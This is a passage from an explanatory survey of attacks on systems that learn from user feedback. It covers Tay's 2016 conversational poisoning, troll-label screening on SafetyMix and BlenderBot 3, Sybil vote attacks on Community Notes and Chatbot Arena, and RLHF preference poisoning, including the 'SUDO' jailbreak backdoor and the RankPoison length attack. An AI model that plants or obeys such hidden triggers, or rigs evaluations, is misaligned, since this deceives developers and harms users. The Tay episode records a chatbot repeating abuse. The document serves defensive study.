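- **Keep a curated test set.** Google calls this a golden dataset. It contains known attacks and normal content, and a new model has to classify them correctly before release.
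- **Do not let complaints trigger penalties directly.** The operator should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence.

The first is an influence limit, and how well it works depends on the price of accounts. Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account then have a total weight of about 7.5. If the spammer spreads them over 200 accounts, with five reports each, the total is about 457. Bursztein notes that similar limits, on how often one account can test a filter, have helped create a busy market in accounts.

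An operator can compare a new filter with the old one without identifying any attacker, but cannot tell from the comparison alone whether a difference comes from an attack or an honest change. If users report a new kind of spam, for example, the new filter should disagree with the old one. The operator can use a curated test set to check whether the disagreements are improvements, but only for the kinds of mail in the set. This check should catch a filter that has begun to accept well-known scams, but could easily miss one that has learned to hide a single company's bids.

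The last rule is the most useful against a campaign like the one on the CNN app. The raters may well have been real people with one account each, so a cap would have achieved little. Timing is a better clue, and the group-detection methods developed for fake reviews and likes can use it. Bursztein also warns against penalising whoever benefits from fake feedback, because attackers often buy likes for innocent people's posts, either to hide which posts are their own or to get those people into trouble.

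Bursztein's post is advice from a practitioner and does not measure how much any of these steps helps.

### What Tay learned from its users

Spam filters misfile mail when they learn from false reports, and a chatbot that learns from abusive users can repeat the abuse to everyone else. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft trained its chatbot Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, then released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, intending it to learn more language from its conversations. A few hours later, somebody on 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay was soon posting similar messages. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours of its release, after it had tweeted more than 95,000 times.

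Much of this involved no learning. If a user told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever the user wrote next. Writing in *Reason* the following day, Walker (2016) called this poorly conceived programming and distinguished it from Tay's ability to learn. One of Tay's developers had promoted that ability at launch, saying that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. Screening the training data would not have stopped the repetition, because the words went straight from a user's message into Tay's public reply.

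Tay also wrote offensive posts that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum interprets this as language Tay had absorbed from the trolls. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive posts of its own.

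That is plausible, but the reply alone doesn't prove it. Tay might have taken the sentence from its original training data or from an earlier user's message. Microsoft at the time blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could refer to either route. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) counts Tay as a case of poisoning through conversation but says the incident yielded little technical information. Nobody outside Microsoft can work out what share of Tay's new training data came from the trolls, or how many of its worst posts would have appeared without them.

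Weeks and colleagues studied chatbots that are periodically retrained on recent conversations. These chatbots learn to imitate the user's side of the conversation, so an abusive user supplies the sentences they will copy and does not need to rate anything. The researchers found that language models posing as users could make a chatbot much more abusive. Filters that remove toxic messages before training worked considerably less well when the attacker reworded the messages to evade them. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence against such attacks, cites earlier work as showing that they require only about 1% of the training set to be toxic conversations.

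Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided the problem by refusing to discuss politics, religion and other contentious subjects, and left the conversation if a user persisted. These refusals make a scandal less likely however abusive content reaches the chatbot, but they also turn away people with sincere questions about religion.

### Helpers and trolls

An alternative is to keep learning from the public and try to work out whom to trust. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta built a test for this called SafetyMix. A classifier must learn to tell safe messages from offensive ones, using messages and labels from both honest users, called helpers, and trolls.

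The messages came from a set of 30,000 that paid workers had written for an earlier project, and 10% of the set was unsafe. Half were ordinary messages, and the workers had written the rest to fool a classifier, for instance by being offensive without swearing. Ju and colleagues assigned the messages to imaginary users and changed the labels to imitate different kinds of troll.

| User | Messages | Labels |
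|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe | Always "safe" |

Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, so there were roughly ten helpers and ten trolls. With standard trolls, around 40% of the labels were false.

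Every screening method starts by dividing the training messages into several parts. It trains a classifier on all but one part, uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. The methods differ in how they handle messages whose predicted label does not match the user's label.

*Example removal* deletes each suspect message. *User removal* deletes everything from a user whose labels contradict the predictions too often. *User-and-example removal* deletes everything from the worst users, then deletes the suspect messages from everyone else.

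The fourth method, called Soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"), gives each message *x* a score and deletes it if the score is too low:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other messages)

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, and *g* is the average of *f* over that user's other messages. The setting α determines how much the message counts relative to the user's record. If α is 1, only the message counts.

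For example, suppose a user labels a message "safe" and the classifier puts the probability that it is safe at 0.7. If the user's other labels average 0.9 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.8. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the method keeps the message in the first case and deletes it in the second, although the classifier gives the label the same probability in both.

Ju and colleagues then trained a final classifier on the remaining data and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table shows its error rates, in per cent, when half of the users were helpers and the other half were the type listed. "Perfect removal" means deleting exactly the messages with false labels, which is possible only because the researchers had created them.

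| Other half of the users | No screening | Example removal | User removal | User-and-example removal | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trolls | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Master trolls | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Lazy trolls | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Safe trolls | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Unsafe trolls | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
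| Gaslight trolls | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

User-and-example removal cut the error from 31% to 12% with standard trolls, and it matched or beat the other three methods against every type of troll. Considering the user's record helps because a troll who gives one false label usually gives more. Removing users alone works less well because it also discards the fifth of a standard troll's labels that are correct, which the classifier can learn from.

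Against standard trolls, the best method found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the messages it deleted had false labels. It must therefore have deleted about 120 of the 200 messages, yet it still reduced the error by more than half. When there were no trolls, it raised the error from 4% to 5%. In these tests, losing honest data did much less harm than keeping false data, although the balance would be different on a site with few trolls.

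### Why screening made gaslight trolls more harmful

Against gaslight trolls, all four methods in the table did worse than no screening. User-and-example removal raised the error from 21% to 28%. Another method, which trains on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction, left the error at 21%.

The screening relies on a classifier trained on data from the same users. With most trolls, the classifier can learn the correct labels from helpers' messages, and the trolls' contradictory labels can then be detected. Gaslight trolls contribute only subtle abuse labelled "safe", and Ju and colleagues point out that the data contains no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. The classifier therefore learns to label subtle abuse as safe. Example removal found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages.

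The filter probably also deletes the helpers' correct warnings. If helpers' messages are unsafe as often as those in the original collection, the helpers in one experiment contribute about ten messages labelled "unsafe", while the trolls contribute about a hundred unsafe messages labelled "safe". A classifier trained on this mixture will tend to answer "safe", so the filter will tend to delete the helpers' "unsafe" messages because their labels disagree with the classifier. The precision figures fit this explanation, since 71% of the messages that example removal deleted had correct labels, as did about a third of those that user-and-example removal deleted.

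It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because user removal deleted nearly two thirds of the trolls' messages and no one else's in this experiment, but still had the highest error, at 38%. The published results don't show why. One possible cause is the separate set of 24 messages that the researchers used to decide when to stop training and to choose thresholds. Those messages came from the same mixture of users, so using them would have favoured settings that accepted the trolls' labels.

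The colluding accounts in the pothole example defeated truth discovery in a similar way, because the method estimated people's reliability from the reports it was supposed to check. A classifier trained on even a small amount of trusted reference data would have an independent way to spot the false labels.

SafetyMix also makes screening by user easier than it would be in practice. Each simulated troll submits about ten messages from one account and never adapts. An attacker with Sybil accounts could submit one message from each, leaving no record to judge. The attacker could also earn a good record before submitting bad messages.

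### Messages from BlenderBot 3's users

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for American adults in August 2022. They had paid workers judge 527 user messages from 81 conversations. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its author had called it safe, as a gaslight troll would.

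This time, they used a classifier that had already been trained on other data. Combining its prediction for each message with its average prediction for the same user's other messages identified poor messages better than using the prediction for each message alone. This supports using a trusted outside classifier, but they only measured how well the method found poor messages and did not train a new chatbot on the messages it kept.

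*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta collected the conversations. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude". Tay had learned during its conversations, but Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 later, in large batches, which left time to inspect the data first.

Paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. The workers agreed with 70% of users' thumbs-up ratings and 79% of their thumbs-down ratings. The thumbs-up figure is low partly because three workers judged each reply, and the researchers counted it as disliked if any of them disliked it.

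### What Meta did with the conversations

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They released more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback for other researchers to study. About 30% of participants were trying to provoke the chatbot or sending toxic messages. That figure is based on a rough definition that counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages.

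That share depended heavily on publicity. When Meta tested the chatbot with a small advertising campaign before the launch, users were much better behaved. After news coverage and social media posts, many more users wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A screening threshold that an operator sets during a quiet trial may therefore not suit the users who arrive after publicity.

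Abusive users often gave honest ratings. Paid workers approved of 92% of the replies that users had liked in ordinary conversations and 81% of those they had liked in adversarial ones, so removing everyone who swears at a chatbot would discard a lot of usable feedback. Even without trolls, the ratings were an imperfect guide to quality. Over all conversations, the workers approved of 90% of liked replies, 83% of unrated replies, and 53% of replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

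Xu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of ratings and tested how often each agreed with three paid workers on whether a reply was good or bad.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Paid workers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Paid workers' ratings and screened users' ratings | 89.2% |

Removing users therefore gained 1.3 percentage points, much less than in SafetyMix. The 22,928 judgements from paid workers were more useful than the 94,428 ratings from users. However, the test favours the paid workers because it measures agreement with people doing the same job under the same instructions.

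Training a smaller version of the chatbot to imitate everything its users had written made its replies worse. Training it on all of BlenderBot 3's own replies made little difference. It improved much more when the researchers used a reward model to label those replies good or bad, then trained the chatbot to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. For the full-sized chatbot, they also discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, paid workers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Members of the public also liked more of its replies, 3.5% against 2.1%, though most replies got no rating.

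This training did not make the chatbot better at handling abuse. In tests on the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies from the smaller version fell from 64% to 60%. Xu and colleagues then trained the chatbot on the abusive conversations, replacing each of its unsafe replies with a polite suggestion to change the subject. They also trained it not to change the subject in harmless conversations, because otherwise it did so far too often. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, with no loss of quality as measured by the reward model. But they used the same safety classifier to identify unsafe replies for training and to score the results, so the test could not reveal any kind of abuse that the classifier failed to recognise.

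## Public votes that rank notes and chatbots, from 2021

Some platforms use votes from users to decide which corrections appear under a post, or which company's model comes first in a public ranking, rather than to train a chatbot. In January 2021, Twitter launched Birdwatch, a programme that let volunteers in the United States write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Twitter is now X, Birdwatch is now Community Notes, and Meta, TikTok and Google have similar programmes.

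### From a supermajority to bridging

At first, Twitter accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. A note that appealed to only one political side could pass if few people from the other side rated it, and an organised group could supply the favourable ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) described the replacement, a form of *bridging*, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

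Before the change, Twitter tested several ranking methods in a survey of 7,387 users. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the new method's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those from the simpler methods, and Democrats about three points. But Twitter's researchers had used this survey to choose the new method, and choosing a method this way tends to overstate its effect. In a second survey with different notes, the new method's reduction was 26%.

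### How X scores a note

Ratings form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and most of the cells are empty. *Matrix factorisation* explains the filled cells using a few numbers for each row and each column. Community Notes predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

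- μ is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes.
- i_u is the rater's generosity compared with other people's.
- f_u is the rater's position on a single scale of opinion, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the approval that remains after allowing for all of this. It is the note's score, and X publishes the note only if the score reaches 0.40.

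The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings together. It has no labels for anyone's politics, but the resulting scale usually corresponds to left and right. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of μ and each *i*, but only 0.03 times the square of each *f*, so the fit attributes approval to shared opinion where possible.

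Suppose 50 people rate each of two notes, and every rater is at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the scale. Let μ and every i_u be 0.17, the typical value in *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Holding the raters' own numbers fixed and applying X's penalties gives the following scores.

| Note | "Helpful" from raters at +0.5 | "Helpful" from raters at −0.5 | Overall approval | Score |
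|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 45 | 0 of 5 | 90% | 0.19 |
| B | 21 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 84% | 0.42 |

Both notes would have passed the old rule, but only B passes the new one. For note A, the fit sets f_n at 0.83, which gives predicted ratings of 0.95 for its supporters and 0.12 for its opponents. The difference of opinion accounts for most of A's positive ratings, so its score is low.

More votes from the same side would not be enough for note A to succeed. If every rater were at +0.5 and approved, its score could not exceed 0.29, however many raters there were. If the penalties on the *i* and *f* values were equal, the limit would be 0.53, and one-sided support could be enough.

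The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero. On the assumptions above, a note that everybody on both sides likes needs 14 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met X's other main conditions and found that a third would pass if they kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Many never get enough ratings because people stop looking at the post. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

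### Accounts that pretend to disagree

A rater's position on the scale depends only on their past votes. Selvam and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this to make a group of accounts look politically diverse. Older fake-profile attacks on recommender systems made fake users resemble real customers, whereas these accounts also have to differ from one another.

The attacker first gives each account a target position and has it rate other people's notes as someone at that position would. Suppose a note has a score of 0.1 and a position of 0.9. The formula predicts a rating of 0.80 from an account at +0.4 and 0.08 from one at −0.4, so the first votes "helpful" and the second "not helpful". X publishes its code and ratings, but the ratings appear 48 hours late, so the attacker has to estimate the scores and positions of new notes. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network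 to estimate them from a note's text alone. In their simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4.

Next, the accounts all vote for the note the attacker wants to promote. If ten accounts at +0.4 vote for note A, its score rises only from 0.19 to 0.21. If the ten are at −0.4, where the opponents are, the score rises to 0.41 and the note passes.

Selvam and colleagues took notes less than two weeks old from X's January 2025 data and calculated how many such votes would push each one over the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

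| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% requires more extreme accounts than the simulation produced. The accounts it did produce could promote 7.0% of the lower half. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected were vulnerable.

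An attacker can also sometimes raise a note's score by voting against it. Suppose 20 people at −0.5 have all called a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.24. If someone at −1 then votes "not helpful", the score rises to 0.28, whereas a "helpful" vote from the same person would raise it only to 0.25. With the raters' positions fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, and the score is the line's height at the centre of the scale. A low rating at the far end tilts the line so that it is higher at the centre.

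Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs $30.50. This covers ten accounts, each with a $3 monthly phone plan, and ten votes at five cents each in wages. It leaves out the votes needed to build the accounts' histories. At 100 votes per account, those would add $50 if people cast them by hand, though software could cast them for less and the accounts could be reused. The accounts must also be at least six months old. A campaign or a company could still easily afford this.

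### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation covers only the matrix factorisation, not X's other safeguards. One checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. According to Social Media Today, X has extended this to coordination between the people who write notes and the people who rate them. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These two safeguards should make it harder to reuse the same ten accounts, but might miss a single attack. A third requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, which the fake accounts can supply.

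The simulation also stops when the note passes the threshold. On X, more people see a note once it is published, and their ratings could take it down again. Other simplifications favour the defender, since a cleverer attacker who chose which notes to rate might need fewer votes.

Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern there. They know the system well but have an interest in it appearing safe. The code and ratings are public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

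### Asking a random sample of raters

The attack works because an account can rate any note its owner chooses. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". It now calculates a note's score a second time using only these solicited ratings, and does not publish the note if the two scores differ by too much.

If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker who wanted ten accounts in that sample would need about 1,000 accounts. Those would cost about $3,000 a month, compared with $30 for ten accounts. Contributors could still rate any note they liked, so honest ones would lose nothing. X could use the solicited ratings as trusted reference data because it chose the raters at random, even though it wouldn't know who they were.

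The hundredfold increase comes from the cost formula, and Selvam and colleagues do not report a test of how many attacks the deployed check stops. The check also needs enough solicited ratings to work. In one group of 11,498 unpublished notes that Laprevotte studied, only 5.5% had the three or more solicited ratings needed for grading. X may collect more for notes close to publication.

### Taking notes down

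The sampling check stops notes from being published, so it does not protect a good note that attackers want to remove. Removal seems to be the easier attack. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring method and tested it on 10,000 pending notes and 10,000 published ones. The attackers had accounts with established voting histories.

| Coordinated accounts | Pending notes they could promote | Published notes they could remove |
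|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |

Many published notes score only just above the threshold. Their median score was 0.416 in Laprevotte's approximate reconstruction, which again leaves out X's other safeguards, including one that sometimes keeps a note up until its score falls below 0.39. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, in simulations, bad raters making up 5–20% of all raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

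People have tried this on the real site. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note correcting one of its claims. The note had passed about three hours after the original post, and it lost its status about a day after the appeal. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since other people were rating the note too. If the subscribers did cause it, they may well have been real people voting sincerely.

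Honest disagreement can block a note just as effectively, because a bridging score measures agreement and people do not always agree on facts. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread on X that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes correcting it, and none won support from both sides despite plenty of ratings.

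Changing the threshold reduces the risk of one attack but raises the risk of the other. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X published earlier. Adding this rule to X's method would have published 39% more notes between November 2025 and August 2026. The share of notes that one established account could remove would have fallen from 24.4% to 5.6%, but the share that five accounts could promote would have risen from 4.0% to 17.7%.

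### Rewarding raters who agree with the result

X's formula for scoring notes adjusts for a rater's politics and generosity, but not for how carefully the person reads. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that everyone's rating otherwise counts equally. They add that the formula treats newcomers as politically neutral, which gives their ratings more effect on a note's score.

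Their alternative replaces i_n with ρ_u × i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a person's past ratings have followed the scores that notes eventually received. Someone whose votes are unrelated to those scores has a ρ_u near zero and little influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy on heavily rated notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated attacks. An attacker could presumably still earn a high ρ_u by voting sensibly on notes that don't matter. The influence limiter for recommender systems is open to the same tactic, but it guarantees a limit on the damage.

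These weights reward agreement with the eventual consensus, as Birdwatch already did in 2022. It ignored raters unless at least 66% of their early ratings matched the result. This rule and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that a note scoring below −0.05 can still count against the people who rated it helpful. Such rules penalise careless and dishonest voters, but also give honest voters a reason to vote for the likely winner.

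### Ranking chatbots by anonymous votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by user votes, without relying on agreement between political sides. A user types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to cheat.

The site ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The model uses the same formula as the reward models described earlier, but it scores whole chatbots instead of single responses. Each chatbot gets one strength score, and the scores are chosen to best fit all the votes at once, so a win against a strong chatbot counts for more than a win against a weak one. On the scale used earlier, a chatbot that wins 60% of its votes against another has a strength 0.41 higher.

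Small differences in strength can decide the order at the top. If two models have been compared 1,000 times and one has won 510 of the votes, 21 extra votes for the other are enough to reverse their order in a ranking of just those two.

An attacker first has to find out which model wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked models "Who are you?" The replies identified the maker or model family more than 90% of the time for every model they asked, but Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name.

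They therefore collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same question and trained a simple classifier to recognise one model by the words it used. With well-chosen questions, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Even the length of the answer was enough to identify the model about 70% of the time. Building the classifiers cost about $440. A developer promoting its own model has easier methods, such as recording everything the model writes and looking for a match.

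### How many votes change a rank

Huang and colleagues simulated the attack on a copy of the leaderboard, using about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise did not vote. The table shows some of their results, where an "interaction" is any question the attacker asks, whether or not a vote follows.

| Change in rank | Attacker's votes | Interactions |
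|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 3,127 votes were less than 0.2% of all votes, but equal to about 7% of the number the fifth-placed model had already received. Models near the bottom were easier to move in the ranking because they had fewer votes.

Most interactions were wasted, because a model chosen at random from 129 appears in only about one pair in 65. The vote totals are about one sixty-fifth of most of the interaction totals, so they seem to leave out mistaken identifications. A classifier with a 5% false alarm rate would mistake other models for the target more often than it found the target. The resulting votes would be spread over many models and do little harm, but they would give the operator more suspicious activity to find.

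Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested three models on a smaller set of votes. All three moved by more than four places when 10% of the votes were adversarial, a much higher share than Huang and colleagues needed. Both teams ran simulations, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a separate study, reports that its researchers also warned the site of the threat in September 2024.

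### Making votes more expensive

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and some detection of malicious users. After Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests, which check whether visitors are human.

Limits per account achieve little if accounts are cheap. If each account can ask 100 questions, an attacker needs 450 accounts for 45,000 interactions. At $0.26 each, the average price of an American phone verification given earlier, the accounts would cost $117. Huang and colleagues suggest that refusing repeated questions may work better, because the attacker would then have to train new classifiers for each question, at about $2.20 per question or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. Refusing repeated questions would not stop developers who can recognise their own model's answers to any question.

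The operator can also compare a user's votes with what honest users tend to prefer. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. Huang and colleagues therefore tested publishing a slightly altered ranking. Honest users vote on the answers, so the alterations don't affect their votes, but attackers who copy the ranking also copy its errors. Larger alterations made attackers easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate.

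### Capping each voter's effect

Another approach limits each voter's influence without trying to identify suspicious voters. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes a method called Mehestan for cases where each person rates only a few of the items. Some people rate everything between four and five stars and others use the whole scale, so the method first converts everyone's scores to a common scale. It then combines them using rules that cap each person's effect on any item's score at a level *L*, which the operator chooses. The method also guarantees that if everybody agrees on how two items compare, the result will reflect that agreement once enough people have taken part. Tournesol, a non-profit site where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve a wider audience, uses rules of this kind.

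One of the rules is a modified median. It chooses the score *z* that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − x_v|

where x_v is voter *v*'s score and zero is neutral. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards neutral, and each voter can pull against it by at most *L*.

In the earlier example of 40 ratings, ten extra fives moved the ordinary median by one star. If three stars is neutral and *L* is 0.1, the modified median moves only from 3.0 to 3.2, and no set of ten extra ratings could move it by more than one star. The cap applies to each account, though, so a hundred Sybil accounts could move it ten times as far if the scale allowed.

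The rule also reduces the effect of honest minorities. If 60 people give a video three stars and 40 give it five, the average is 3.8, but the modified median is 3.0. It would still be 3.0 if the 40 had given it one star. *Robust Sparse Voting* offers a second rule that, under the right conditions, returns the ordinary average and so would count the minority's scores.

Neither rule can give full weight to a very small audience and still keep its cap. Suppose ten Breton speakers each give five stars to a lecture in Breton, and nobody else rates it. With *L* at 0.1, the modified median gives the lecture 4.0, while a lecture in English with a hundred five-star ratings gets 5.0. The operator could raise *L* so that the Breton lecture gets 5.0 too, but ten fake accounts could then do the same for anything that nobody else has rated.

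## False preference labels in language-model training, from 2023

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two answers. Developers train language models on comparisons of the same kind, which they often buy from annotators or download in public datasets. An attacker can *flip* the label on an existing comparison, so that the worse answer counts as the better one, or *insert* new comparisons. Both methods give an attacker more control than a chatbot user has by writing prompts and clicking thumbs-up.

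### What one flipped label changes

In the earlier reward-model example, two scores were two points apart. An honest judgement widened that gap with strength 0.12, and a false one narrowed it with strength 0.88. Flipping a label from honest to false therefore removes 0.12 in one direction and adds 0.88 in the other, a total change of 1. The total is the same for any gap. If the two scores are equal, for example, the flip removes 0.5 in one direction and adds 0.5 in the other.

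For each comparison, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no reward model, adjusts the language model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

Here A is the response labeled "better" and B is the other one. π(A) is the probability the language model now gives A, and π₀(A) is the probability it gave A before this training began. The setting β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

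Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The bracket equals 1.39, σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. Another honest label pushes in the same direction with strength 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If an attacker flips that label, the loss is 1.61 and the push is 0.8 in the opposite direction, so the total change is again 1.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that flipping a preference label has the same effect at every point in training if the model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. An attacker who has the dataset can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance. In a full neural network, the effect generally changes as the model learns.

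### A secret word

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who writes requests for harmful help, ends each one with the word "SUDO", and labels the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The annotator wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any that contain "SUDO".

The researchers trained reward models based on Meta's Llama 2, using about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The table shows how often the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gave the safer answer the higher score.

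| Poisoning rate | Requests without "SUDO" | Requests with "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A rate of 0.5% was only about 212 labels. That was probably enough because no honest annotator had used the word, so no honest labels contradicted the attacker's in comparisons that contained it. Accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the attack.

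The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO, in which the model writes answers and the reward model scores them. It began to respond to the secret word only when about 5% of the labels (roughly 2,100) were false. Three percent was enough if training went through the prompts twice, or if the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, although the murder-only attack had little effect on other subjects. A version with 13 billion parameters was no more resistant.

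One reason for the difference is that the attacker cannot choose what the chatbot writes during PPO. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree. They assumed that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in PPO and never checked the labels. They add that checking may be even harder for a company that automatically learns from millions of chatbot users, who write their own prompts.

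### Longer answers and hidden advertising

A developer could search a dataset for odd words such as "SUDO". Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, designed an attack called RankPoison that flips labels without changing any text. It makes a chatbot give longer answers, which cost more because companies usually charge by length. The attacker chooses the labels in three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer.
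2. Keep those whose two answers get similar scores from an honestly trained reward model. Flipping these does little damage to the chatbot's general behaviour.
3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length.

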